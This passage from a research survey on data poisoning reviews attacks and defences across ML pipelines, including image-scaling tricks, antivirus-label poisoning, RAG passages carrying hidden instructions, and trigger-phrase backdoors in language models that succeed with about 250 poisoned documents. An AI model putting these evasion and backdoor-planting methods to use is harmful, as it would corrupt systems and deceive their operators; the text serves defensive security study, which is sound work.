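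The defender therefore needs outside information or an assumption about how poison differs from natural features. Khaddaj and colleagues assumed that a backdoor is the strongest feature in the data and derived a detector with a guarantee. Esfandiari and colleagues point out that the guaranteed version can take far too long to run, although an approximation works in practice. The 2025 theorem instead assumes that the defender has a clean dataset. If that dataset has no magenta squares, their later appearance is suspicious.

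A model that classifies any jet with a magenta square as an airliner is unreliable whether an attacker or a photo agency added the square, so an operator may not need to know where it came from.

Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, describe an attack in which no individual image has to look wrong. It targets models that generate images, and it changes how often two features occur together while leaving the overall frequency of each feature unchanged. Suppose a dataset has 100 photos of people. Half of the people are smiling and half wear hats, and the two features are unrelated. The attacker replaces ten smiling people without hats with ten smiling people in hats, and ten unsmiling people in hats with ten unsmiling people without them:

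| | Smiling, hat | Smiling, no hat | Not smiling, hat | Not smiling, no hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| After | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 |

There are still 50 smiles and 50 hats, but the correlation between them has risen from 0 to 0.4. A model trained on these photos would tend to put hats on smiling people.

In one test on photos of celebrities, the attack raised the correlation between a slightly open mouth and lipstick in the generated images from 0.13 to 0.48. Image quality stayed about the same. Mohus and colleagues also found no significant difference in how often each feature appeared, but their test could have missed a large shift because it compared only ten clean models with ten poisoned ones, and the models varied widely. In one comparison, the share of generated faces with high cheekbones ranged from about 6% to 51% across the 20 models.

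The strongest version of the attack also replaces much of the training set, 58% in one example. Smaller attacks had smaller effects, and the change in correlation was significant once the attacker controlled more than about 10% of the training set.

A defender who knows how often each pair of features should occur together can detect the attack by counting. With 40 labelled features, there are only 780 pairs. Mohus and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic because an attacker can choose features that nobody has labelled, or combine three or more. With 1,000 features, a computer can easily count the pairs, of which there are about 500,000, but there are 166 million groups of three. The harder problem is knowing which features to measure and what their normal rates are. Even if the defender knows this, every replacement photo can be genuine, so the defender would have to rebalance the data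 instead of looking for bad images.

### Filters designed to find influence

Some recent defences try to measure influence directly. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) does this for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model reads passages from a database before answering a question. The poison is in the retrieved passages, not the training data, so the results apply to data poisoning only by analogy. They are still a useful test of the argument, because the model usually reads only about ten passages and the defender can observe how it uses them.

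As a language model writes, it gives each earlier word an attention weight, which roughly indicates how much it draws on that word. Choudhary and colleagues calculated each passage's share of the total weight. If one poisoned passage has to outweigh nine clean ones, it will probably receive an unusually large share. Their filter repeatedly removes the passage with the largest share. It stops when the variance of the shares falls below a threshold or when it has removed as many passages as the defender expects to be poisoned.

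Given a clean and a corrupted set of passages from a successful attack, a detector based on this variance picked the corrupted set 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. In one test, an attack that hid instructions in a passage made Llama 2 give the attacker's answer to 88.2% of questions, and the filter reduced this to 1.6%. With a version of DeepSeek-R1, the same filter settings reduced the rate only from 49.6% to 25.6%.

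The method depends on the influence being concentrated. Suppose one of ten passages receives 37% of the attention and the others 7% each. The variance of these percentages is 81, far above the threshold of 26.2 that Choudhary and colleagues used. If three poisoned passages receive 17% each and the other seven 7% each, the variance is only 21, which passes even though the poisoned passages together receive 51% of the attention. As with the averaging learner, an attacker who can insert more points can make each one less conspicuous.

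Choudhary and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the filter and searched for wording that would avoid concentrated attention. These attacks succeeded up to 35% of the time. They required full access to the model and the other passages, and took up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) per question. The researchers could therefore test only 20 questions per dataset, which makes the success rates rough estimates.

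TraceGuard, the filter by Li and colleagues, applies the idea to training sets of captioned images. It looks for patterns that influential poison is likely to create, because measuring influence itself would require training the model first. One such pattern is the same phrase appearing with images that have little in common. The filter ranks every example by several of these patterns and removes those that score highly on more than one. It chooses how much to remove without knowing how much poison there is.

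Across 19 attack settings, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of the settings, the attack's success rate was then 1% or less. If 1,000 of a million examples were poisoned, these average rates would leave 16 poisoned examples and discard about 54,000 clean ones. That loss may be acceptable for a large collection of web images, but less so if the discarded examples are the only ones showing something rare.

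Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't guarantee a visible difference between poisoned and clean examples, because ordinary captions also repeat phrases and sometimes fit their images badly. In tests, TraceGuard missed some attacks designed with full knowledge of it, and it removed data from collections that contained no poison. An attack needs enough influence to work, but it doesn't have to produce the patterns that TraceGuard measures.

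Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could produce a trace that would take too long to find. Lukas and Kerschbaum cite a 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that attackers who control the training process can plant undetectable backdoors. The proof does not cover attackers who only supply data, who have less control because the victim's training procedure sets the model's parameters.

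## Attacks through preprocessing, labelling and data collection

A detector can only find poison in the data it examines, and the learner often receives a different version of that data. Between inspection and training, software may shrink an image, attach a label, rescale a feature or discard most of a web page. These steps can hide poison from the defender, but some can also weaken it.

### Images that change when software shrinks them

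Most image classifiers accept pictures of one fixed size, such as 224 × 224 pixels, so the pipeline must shrink larger photos before training. Common shrinking methods, such as bilinear scaling, use only some of the original pixels. When an image is reduced from 256 × 256 pixels to 32 × 32, each pixel in the small image stands for a block of 64 original pixels, but bilinear scaling calculates it from at most four of them.

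If every pixel in the block has a brightness of 200 and an attacker changes those four to 40, the block's average brightness falls only to 190. Someone looking at the full-size image sees a little noise at most, but the pixel in the small image now has a brightness of 40. By repeating this across the picture, an attacker can make a photo of a sheep turn into a photo of a wolf when the software shrinks it. This breaks the assumption that the defender, who inspects the full-size photo, sees the same picture as the learner.

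Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used this trick to hide two kinds of poison in CIFAR-10 images that they had enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels. One was a backdoor triggered by a black square in the corner. With 5% of the training images altered, the backdoor worked almost every time, and hiding the square did not make it less reliable. However, the hidden square left unusual noise in the corner, which a careful reviewer might notice.

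The other attack blended a faint copy of one picture, such as a photo of a particular dog, into many correctly labelled photos of cats. A model trained on these photos learned to classify that dog as a cat. Blending alone left the faint dog visible to a reviewer. Adding the scaling trick made it invisible even on close inspection and made the attack only slightly less successful.

A defender can look for hidden pictures by shrinking an image, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original. A normal photo becomes blurred, while a manipulated one becomes a different picture. Quiring and Rieck tested one comparison that counts the pixels at each brightness and another that measures how far those pixels lie from the centre of the image.

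The brightness count caught 94.5% of the blended pictures and the distance measure caught 48.2%, each with 1% of genuine images wrongly flagged. Neither could reliably detect the hidden squares, because a small square hardly changes the statistics of a whole image. Quiring and Rieck then designed an adaptive attack, which adjusted the hidden picture so that its brightness counts resembled those of the visible one. This made the blended pictures much harder to detect and reduced the attack's success only slightly.

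Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020) proposed better comparisons in *Decamouflage*. They measured differences in individual pixels and in image structure, and looked for signs of hidden information in the image's frequencies. Their combined detector was 99.8% accurate even without knowledge of the attack algorithm. However, their examples hide one whole picture inside another. The detector may do less well against a hidden backdoor trigger such as a small square, which leaves a smaller difference.

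An operator can also prevent the attack by shrinking images with a method that uses every pixel. In the example, averaging all 64 pixels gives 190, so the dark pixel never appears. Kim and colleagues warn that such methods can leave faint traces of the hidden picture and may not be compatible with existing software.

A simpler precaution is to inspect images after shrinking them, so that reviewers and filters check what the learner will receive. Quiring and Rieck note that defences against the poison itself would also have to run after shrinking, but they didn't test any. The attacker also has to know the shrinking method and the final size, which are often easy to guess because only a few are common.

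### Labels from antivirus programs

In the paper presenting their 2012 attack, Biggio and colleagues doubted that an attacker could control labels assigned by trusted people. But programs now assign many labels, and an attacker can often test how a program will label poisoned data before submitting it.

Developers of malware detectors often label their training files with the verdicts of antivirus programs. Many use VirusTotal, a public service that scans each uploaded file with more than 70 antivirus engines. These engines still rely heavily on exact byte patterns, whereas a learned detector usually uses broader properties of a file. A tiny change to a file can therefore reverse an antivirus verdict while barely affecting the properties the learned detector uses.

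In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this disagreement to poison malware detectors in two directions. In evasion, the antivirus engines label a slightly altered malicious file as harmless, and a detector trained on that label later lets the original malware through. In defamation, the engines label an altered harmless program as malicious, and the detector later blocks the original program. The defender inspects the antivirus verdict, but the learner receives familiar features with the wrong label. Both attacks break the assumption that the verdict describes the features the detector learns from.

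The attacker needs to see the antivirus verdicts but doesn't need to know anything about the learned detector. Yang and colleagues tested 13 antivirus engines and eight detectors with very different features, such as raw bytes, program instructions and images made from files. On average, they reversed the verdict on 91% of malicious files. They also found a way to make ten of the 13 engines flag harmless files, which worked on 86% of the files on average.

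They then chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless files as targets, added altered versions of all of them to the training data and retrained the detectors. One set of experiments used labels from Microsoft Defender. The other combined the results of all 13 engines and labelled a file harmless only if every engine classified it as harmless. The table shows how often the detectors misclassified the unaltered targets.

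| Altered versions per target | Share of the combined training set, all targets | Success with Defender's labels | Success with labels from 13 engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22% | 64.6% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.40% | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.96% | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 1.87% | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 3.71% | 97.9% | 92.1% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that 100 altered versions are only 0.06% of the training set. That is the poison for a single target, whereas the detectors in the table trained on the poison for all 60 targets at once. In separate tests with one target at a time, 100 altered versions were enough for the attack to work on all eight detectors, whether the target was a well-known piece of malware or a harmless program.

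The poison hardly affected how the detectors classified other files. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 97.4% without poison and never fell by more than 0.15 percentage points with it. A curated test set like the one Bursztein recommends would therefore not reveal the attack unless it happened to include the targets.

Six defences, including the sphere and slab filters, a loss filter and Levine and Feizi's voting method, did little to stop the attack. With labels from 13 engines, the average success rate fell from 92.1% to between 82.1% and 86.7%, depending on the defence. The filters removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, which was enough to include every poisoned file, but those files were too similar to ordinary ones to rank first.

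The test of voting was easier for the attacker because it used only five models, whereas Levine and Feizi had used between 50 and 3,000. With about 100 altered versions of each target, the attacker could poison all five parts of the training data, in which case the certificate provides no guarantee.

Yang and colleagues also submitted altered files to VirusTotal. For 30 harmless files, the average number of engines raising an alarm rose from 0 to 25.9. Dataset builders often label a file malicious at about ten alarms, so defamation looks practical. For 30 malicious files, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, so most would still be labelled malicious. In the study, evasion therefore worked with 13 engines but not with the full service. Yang and colleagues also assume that dataset builders would collect the attacker's files.

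The attack needs many near-copies of the same file, so Yang and colleagues recommend finding groups of very similar files and limiting their number or their weight in training. They didn't test this, but the attack succeeded much less often with five altered versions per target than with 100. They also suggest checking files by other means when the engines' results differ, which could catch a harmless program that only a third of the engines flag as malicious.

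### Scaling and feature selection

Some preprocessing steps depend on values calculated from the data. For example, a common way to rescale a feature is to subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation. If the operator calculates both from the received data, an attacker who contributes some of that data can change how every record is rescaled.

Suppose a feature has 100 clean values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker adds one value of 100. The standard deviation rises to almost 10, so rescaling shrinks the clean values to about a tenth of their normal range. The feature then has little effect on a learner that compares distances. A linear learner would need a weight about ten times as large to give the feature the same influence, and a penalty on large weights discourages that.

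Removing the extreme value afterwards doesn't help unless the operator also recalculates the scale. Otherwise, the defender inspects a dataset with no poison in it, but the learner receives honest values that the poison has distorted. The attack violates one of the two assumptions behind learner-only analysis, that preprocessing is fixed.

A distorted scale can also hide poison from a later filter. Suppose the operator rescales first and then removes every value beyond 3. A single value of 100 becomes about 9.9, and the filter removes it. But if the attacker adds twelve values of 100, the standard deviation rises to about 31, so the poisoned values become 2.9 and pass. Filters with poisoned class centres have the same weakness. An operator can avoid it by calculating the scale from trusted data, or by using statistics, such as the median, that a few extreme values barely affect.

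Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time*, studied attackers who change raw data before the defender transforms it. In their main example, someone selling a company manipulates its past profits, perhaps by moving sales from one quarter to another, so that the buyer's model forecasts high profits.

Suppose the buyer predicts each quarter's profit from the two before it, and the past profits are 10, 12, 11, 13, 14 and 15. The software turns these six numbers into four training examples:

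| Features | Value to predict |
|---|---|
| 10, 12 | 11 |
| 12, 11 | 13 |
| 11, 13 | 14 |
| 13, 14 | 15 |

The third quarter's profit of 11 appears in three of the examples, once as the value to predict and twice as a feature. If the seller changes it to 9, all three examples change. An analysis that let the attacker alter each of the twelve numbers in the table separately would include many attacks impossible in practice. One that let the attacker change only features, or only the values to predict, would miss this attack.

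The attacker can calculate the effect of a change in two parts, using the chain rule:

effect of a raw value on the model = (effect of the training examples on the model) × (effect of the raw value on the training examples).

The first factor is the same one used in attacks on the learner, and the second describes the preprocessing. With several preprocessing steps, the attacker multiplies by one factor for each. Smooth preprocessing therefore provides little protection against an attacker who knows what it does.

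Alfeld and colleagues tested the method on 100 artificial time series of 100 values each. The defender predicted each value from the previous seven, and the attacker tried to move the defender's model towards a chosen target. Allowing a total change eight times as large lowered the attacker's remaining loss by only about a quarter for the nearest targets, from 0.393 to 0.294, and by a fifth for the most distant ones. The loss also rose much faster than the distance between the defender's original model and the target. Under the tightest limit, the most distant targets were 17% further away than the nearest ones but left a loss 84% higher. The researchers couldn't explain this, but they doubted that local optima were the cause, because allowing larger changes kept lowering the loss. They mention centring and standardising as other steps an attacker must account for, but all their experiments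 are on time series.

Poisoned data can also change which features the learner receives. Suppose a spam filter keeps only the words whose frequencies differ most between spam and ham. The word "meeting" appears in 40% of 1,000 ham messages and 2% of 1,000 spam messages, a difference of 38 percentage points. If an attacker sends 300 spam messages containing the word, its frequency in spam rises to about 25% and the difference falls to about 15 points. The word may then drop off the list, in which case the classifier can no longer use it, even if many honest examples contain it.

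In the 2015 PDF experiments by Xiao and colleagues, a small amount of poison made LASSO's choice of features little better than random. But the attack assumed that the strength of the penalty stayed the same however much poison the attacker added. A real operator might choose a different strength for poisoned data.

### Choosing settings with poisoned data

Operators usually choose the strength of the penalty on large weights by experiment. In cross-validation, they split the training data into, say, five parts, train on four and measure the error on the fifth. They repeat this until they have tested on every part, then pick the strength with the lowest average error. This assumes that the held-back data is clean. If an attacker has poisoned the training data, every part is likely to contain poison, so the procedure favours models that fit the poison.

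Suppose 20% of the combined data is poisoned and the operator compares two strengths:

| Penalty | Error on clean examples | Error on poisoned examples | Error in cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5% | 100% | 24% |
| Weak | 12% | 20% | 13.6% |

Cross-validation favours the weak penalty, although the strong one gives a better model. With a clean validation set, the operator would see only the errors on clean examples and choose the strong penalty.

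Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, built this choice into the attacker's problem. The defender picks the penalty strength λ to minimise the loss on a trusted validation set V, and the attacker picks the poison P to maximise it:

minimise over λ, maximise over P: A(V, w*), where w* is the w that minimises T(D ∪ P, λ, w).

The attacker knows V but can't change it. The attacker searches by following gradients, as in the earlier attacks, and the defender simultaneously adjusts λ using the gradient of the same loss.

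The experiments used pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images and 500 or 1,000 trusted ones. The attacker replaced up to 35% of the training images. For logistic regression, the results depended on how the defender chose the penalty:

- With no penalty, or one chosen by cross-validation on clean data and then kept fixed, the attack was very effective.
- A fixed, very strong penalty limited the damage but made the model less accurate when there was no attack, especially on CIFAR-10.
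- A penalty chosen with the trusted images gave about the same accuracy as no penalty when the data was clean. Under heavy poisoning, it did about as well as the very strong one.

The chosen penalty became stronger as the attacker added poison, up to a point, which counteracted the poison's effect on the weights. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that earlier studies with fixed settings, including the one by Xiao and colleagues, were too pessimistic. In this case, analysing more of the pipeline makes the attacker look weaker because the extra step, choosing the penalty, uses trusted data.

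More trusted data did not always help the defender. With a learned penalty, the error rose with the size of the trusted validation set on two of the datasets and fell on the third. The attacker in these experiments also used the validation set to design the poison, and a larger set made the poison work better on new images. An attacker who couldn't see the validation set wouldn't gain this advantage.

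A strong penalty isn't always safer either. In the Enron tests by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, strengthening the penalty generally increased the damage from poison that had passed a centre-distance filter. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say the results are not directly comparable because the threat models differ. An operator who uses an outlier filter would have to test the penalty and the filter together.

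### Using fewer features

If an attacker can exploit every feature the learner uses, removing some features should leave less to exploit. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) proves a result of this kind for linear and logistic regression. The learner in the proof defends against extreme points by limiting the influence of any one gradient when it combines the gradients of all the training points at each step, for example by shortening every gradient above a certain length.

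Limiting each pull doesn't limit the total if the poisoned points all pull the same way. In a model with many parameters, honest gradients point in so many different directions that they mostly cancel out. With d parameters, each honest point contributes only about 1/√d of its pull in the right direction, whereas a poisoned point can put its full pull behind the attacker's goal. Leaving out constant factors, 10,000 honest points and 100 poisoned ones compare like this:

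| Parameters | Honest pull in the right direction | Poisoned pull |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 100 |

Hoang's theorem says that with H honest and P poisoned points, the attacker can almost certainly make training stop at any model they like once

d ≥ 169 × (H/P)².

With one poisoned point for every 100 honest ones, this happens at about 1.7 million parameters. The defender wrongly assumes that limiting each point's influence also limits their combined influence. The defender checks how strongly each point influences the learner, but many modest influences in the same direction add up.

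The theorem has demanding conditions. Honest features must be spread evenly in all directions, which real features rarely are. There must also be at least 6,272 × d × ln d honest points, where d is the number of model parameters. For a model with 1.7 million parameters, that is about 150 billion points. Hoang gives a variant for smaller datasets, which requires at least 728 × √(H ln d) poisoned points, where H is the number of honest points. For the same model and a million honest points, that is about 2.8 million poisoned points, far more than the honest data.

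The experiments suggest that the problem starts much earlier. On artificial data and on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, adding features at first improved the poisoned models and then made them worse. The best model used fewer features as the amount of poison increased. In one linear regression test, two poisoned points among 5,002 did serious damage. However, the attacker in these experiments submitted harmful gradients directly instead of training examples. For linear and logistic regression, there is a training example that produces any given gradient, but that example may not have valid pixel values or word counts.

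*Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022) tested dimensionality reduction as a defence for a learner that classifies each example by its nearest neighbours. Reducing MNIST images to 32 features made the attack 26% less effective at the smallest attack budget and 12% less effective at the largest, while raising the error on clean data by less than one percentage point. The same defence reduced accuracy more on a second dataset.

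These results support using fewer features to limit damage, but not as a complete defence. Feature reduction is also part of the pipeline, so if the operator calculates the new features from poisoned data, the attacker can influence which information is kept, just as a cluster of poisoned points can influence the directions in an SVD filter.

### Counting poisoned documents in language-model data

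Much of a language model's training text comes from the public web. Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor grows with model size. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

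| Model size | Clean text, in tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

An attacker who controlled 0.1% of the larger dataset would have about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment, over 600 times as many as the attack needed. Even a defence that tolerates only up to 0.001% poison would have to withstand about 1,550 documents in this dataset. Threat models for backdoors therefore need to state a number of documents as well as a fraction.

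Souly and colleagues got similar results in other experiments. In one, they continued training a partly trained model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when they fine-tuned finished chat models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

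This differs from the averaging learner, where doubling the honest data roughly halves the effect of five poisoned values. A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract the poison. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples. The fraction of poisoned data may still matter for attacks that try to make a model worse at everything, because neither explanation applies to them.

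The main experiments put all 250 documents straight into the training data, without the losses of a real pipeline.

### Do curation filters remove the poison?

Companies filter web text before training on it, mainly to remove spam, duplicates and badly written pages. Graf and colleagues measured how many web pages with planted comments passed each stage of filtering. Rules about length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed an English-only filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a trained quality classifier. Overall, 5.5% of the pages passed all three stages.

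The filter removes almost 95% of the poisoned pages, but it also removes most ordinary pages. It scores each page as a whole, so whether a poisoned comment survives depends largely on the page around it. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, probably because two different pages don't become duplicates when they contain the same comment. Filtering by page quality relies on the false assumption that a good page contains no harmful text, and the learner receives every sentence on the pages that pass.

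In one test, *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared ordinary English web pages with text from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately corrupted text. A trained classifier from a well-known curation pipeline scored 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text high enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of the web pages. Used alone, the classifier would therefore make the poison's share of the data almost four times as large. Much of the raw web is poorly written, so fluent text scores well even when it is false.

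The researchers also tested poison from three published attacks, which targeted a review classifier, a code-completion model and a chat model. They ran each poisoned collection and its clean counterpart through several curation pipelines and a series of individual filters. The shares of poisoned and clean text that survived never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poison survived more often. For the poisoned reviews, the only loss came from a filter that rejects text a language model predicts poorly. The published pipelines in *Anti-AI in the Wild* don't include this filter. The filter might also catch the gibberish documents used by Souly and colleagues, but not a backdoor built from fluent text.

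Image collections rely even more on trained models to decide what to keep. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, describe two common methods. One keeps images that a model finds match their captions, and the other keeps images that resemble a small trusted set. An attacker can get a convincing image past either filter, since neither checks for poison. Gupta and Passerone propose adding a separate detector trained on examples of poisoned images. They tested it on 176,200 images with three kinds of attack, including images from datasets not used in its training.

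When an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents in the training data, a filter that treats poison like any other text only forces the attacker to publish more of them. If 43% of poisoned documents survive the filter, the attacker has to publish about 590 to get 250 into the training data. If 5.5% survive, the attacker has to publish about 4,500.

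## Whether worst-case analysis should cover the whole system

A spam filter has about seven stages, from collecting mail to testing the finished model, and an attack on one stage doesn't tell the operator how badly the whole system could fail. Paudice and colleagues therefore wanted worst-case analysis to cover the entire system. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A security claim is about the system that people actually use.
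2. That system includes steps before training, such as labelling, scaling and filtering.
3. Those steps can change which attack does the most damage.
4. To find the worst case, an analyst therefore has to model an attacker who faces all of them.

A claim's purpose determines whether it has to be about the deployed system. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes between protecting a system from an adversary who will attack it and using attacks to measure progress in machine learning. A researcher who wants to know why linear classifiers are so sensitive to distant points can ignore the filter, but an operator who promises customers that their mail is safe has to account for it.

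There is good evidence that real systems include these extra steps. In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), practitioners often described one or more pipelines, whereas researchers had mostly studied an isolated model. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer has to get past all of them. The early layers block large-scale attacks, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom.

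In the Spambase experiment, label flipping did more damage than the optimal attack once a filter was in place, which supports the claim that these steps can change which attack is worse. But it doesn't automatically follow that worst-case analysis should cover the whole system, because an analysis of the learner alone might pick the wrong attack and still give a safe upper limit on the damage.

### When learner-only analysis gives a safe limit

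Let E(S) be the error of the model that the learner produces from a training set S. As before, D is the clean data and P is the poison, and the attacker can add at most k points. The worst case for the learner alone is

M = the highest E(D ∪ P) over all sets P of at most k points.

Now suppose the operator adds a filter that removes some or all of the poison but keeps every clean point, and that the rest of the preprocessing stays exactly as it was. M is still a safe limit:

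1. The attacker submits P, and the filter lets through some part of it, P′.
2. The learner trains on D ∪ P′.
3. P′ contains at most k points, so the attacker in the learner-only analysis could have submitted P′ directly.
4. M is the highest error over all such sets, so E(D ∪ P′) is at most M.

How the filter decides what to remove doesn't matter, even if the poison influences its rule, as long as the filter keeps every clean point.

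The limit may be too high to be useful. In the first averaging example, where the attacker could place values at 100 but the filter removed everything beyond 3, the limit is 33 times too high. It is also the same for every filter that meets the conditions, so an operator can't use it to choose between them.

M also has to be the true maximum. The published "optimal" attacks don't guarantee this, because their searches can stop at a local maximum. In the Enron tests in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, for example, the min-max attack did more damage than the influence attack with the same amount of poison. A safe limit needs a proven bound, such as the certified bounds for convex learners.

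### How the limit fails

A filter that removes clean points can make the worst case worse. Suppose 90 of the 100 honest values are 0.3 and the other ten are spread evenly from −3 to −2.4, so the mean is 0. Only values from −3 to 3 are valid. The filter removes the ten values farthest from their fifth-nearest neighbour, and the attacker adds ten values at 3.

| | Mean without poison | Mean with ten poisoned values |
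|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.27 |
| Filter | 0.30 | 0.57 |

Without the filter, ten valid values can shift the mean by at most 0.27. With the filter, the same ten values shift it by 0.57, because they are clustered and pass the filter, which removes the scattered honest values on the other side. More than half of this shift occurs even without an attack. For the same reason, defences such as TRIM can leave a model worse off than having no defence.

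An analyst can repair the limit by also letting the attacker in the learner-only analysis delete clean points. If the filter removes at most r clean points, the worst case over all attacks that add k points and delete r is a safe limit. In the example, adding ten and deleting ten gives exactly 0.57. In the Enron tests, a safe limit would have to allow for about 337 changes to the training set (124 additions and 213 deletions). Such a limit will often be too pessimistic, because it assumes the deleted points are those whose loss does the most harm, and the filter's rule may remove others.

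The limit can also fail when poison changes the preprocessing, for example by changing the scale of a feature. The learner then receives versions of the clean points that the learner-only analysis didn't cover. Poison can also affect the choice of penalty strength, and Paudice and colleagues pointed out that no earlier attack had included this effect.

This failure is easier to repair when the operator chooses from a short list. With five possible penalty strengths, the analyst can calculate the learner-only limit for each and take the highest. That limit holds even if the attacker controls which strength the operator picks. For a scale that could take any value, using trusted data is simpler.

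A processing step can give the attacker abilities that an analysis of the learner alone would rule out. Suppose an operator has 900 ham messages and 100 spam messages, and balances the classes by counting each spam message several times. If an attacker sends ten more spam messages, each of the 110 counts about 8.2 times to match the 900 ham messages, so the attacker's ten have the influence of 82. A limit calculated for ten poisoned points would not cover this. Automatic labelling can also let an attacker choose labels when an analyst assumed this was impossible, and resizing an image can give the learner a different picture from the one a reviewer approved.

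To avoid this mistake, the analyst has to define the attacker's budget at the point where data enters the system, then work out how that budget has changed by the time the data reaches the learner.

### Can anyone analyse a whole system?

Rigorous analysis of a whole system may be impossible in practice. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on attacks against language models already studies problems that are too vague and too hard to evaluate. They compare six research areas on seven difficulties, such as defining success, searching for strong attacks and reproducing results, and poisoning is the only area with all seven.

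Some of the difficulties come from the pipeline. Developers train a language model in several stages, and a later stage can overwrite poison from an earlier one. To measure the poison's effect, researchers need a clean model for comparison, and one training run can cost millions of dollars. Companies also add processing before and after the model and change that processing without notice, so outsiders may not know which system they are testing. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding work on small, precisely defined problems. They argue that if researchers can't make progress on those, there is little hope for the broader ones.

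This is a strong argument against requiring an exact worst case for every system, but it is weaker for a spam filter, which an operator can quickly retrain and easily compare with a clean version. Researchers can also learn something about larger systems by studying smaller ones, as Souly and colleagues did by testing backdoors on language models of different sizes.

Rando and colleagues also accept that demonstrating an attack on a loosely defined problem can be valuable when the potential harm is clear and immediate. They ask researchers to say whether a paper is about real-world security or scientific understanding. By that standard, a learner-only result is a legitimate scientific result, as long as nobody presents it as a measure of a deployed system's security.

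An analyst can also use an attack graph to avoid searching every possible attack on the system. The graph maps the steps an attacker could take and shows which steps make others possible. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) uses graphs that combine attacks on machine learning with ordinary computer intrusions. If such a graph shows that only a few routes lead to the training data, the analyst can simulate just those.

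### Testing a defence with attacks designed for it

Even a test that looks thorough can miss an attack that defeats the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 published defences against evasion. Almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but Tramèr and colleagues got around all 13 and reduced accuracy substantially below what the designers had reported.

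They didn't need new techniques. A common mistake had been to reuse an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Their advice includes several points that also apply to poisoning:

- Attack the complete defence, including preprocessing, wherever possible.
- Look for the one or two parts that the defence depends on, because attacking those may be enough.
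- Choose an objective that rises only when the attack really gets stronger.
- Start with a simple attack and make it more complicated only if it fails.

The smooth penalties from the earlier stealthy attacks can break the rule about objectives, because the filter may remove the highest-scoring points. Testing with only such an objective would make the filter look much better than it is.

Preprocessing often includes steps with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Tramèr and colleagues describe how an attacker can get around this by using the real step to calculate the model's output and a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. If a step only cleans up an input slightly, it is often good enough to ignore that step when calculating the gradient. Paudice and colleagues used a rougher version of this idea on Spambase, treating each feature as continuous during the search and rounding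 it to 0 or 1 at the end.

The main difference between evasion and poisoning is how much computation an attacker needs to test a change. An evasion attacker can test each change on a finished model, whereas a poisoning attacker may have to retrain the model. This may be partly why adaptive tests came later to poisoning. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) found only a few adaptive attacks in the poisoning literature and concluded that researchers knew little about the limits of existing defences. Testing practice in 2026 is mixed. TraceGuard was tested against attackers who knew its filter, but BayesClean was not.

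Tramèr and colleagues also conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. An operator can automatically rerun earlier attacks after every update, but withstanding them doesn't show that the updated system is secure.

### Reusing results when the system changes

A learner-only result can apply to thousands of systems, whereas a whole-system result may apply to just one, and only until the operator changes the filter. The derivation above shows that a limit proven for a learner also holds for any pipeline that keeps all the clean data, leaves the preprocessing unchanged and gives the attacker no new abilities. If researchers publish these conditions with the limit, an operator can check whether a pipeline meets them without repeating the proof.

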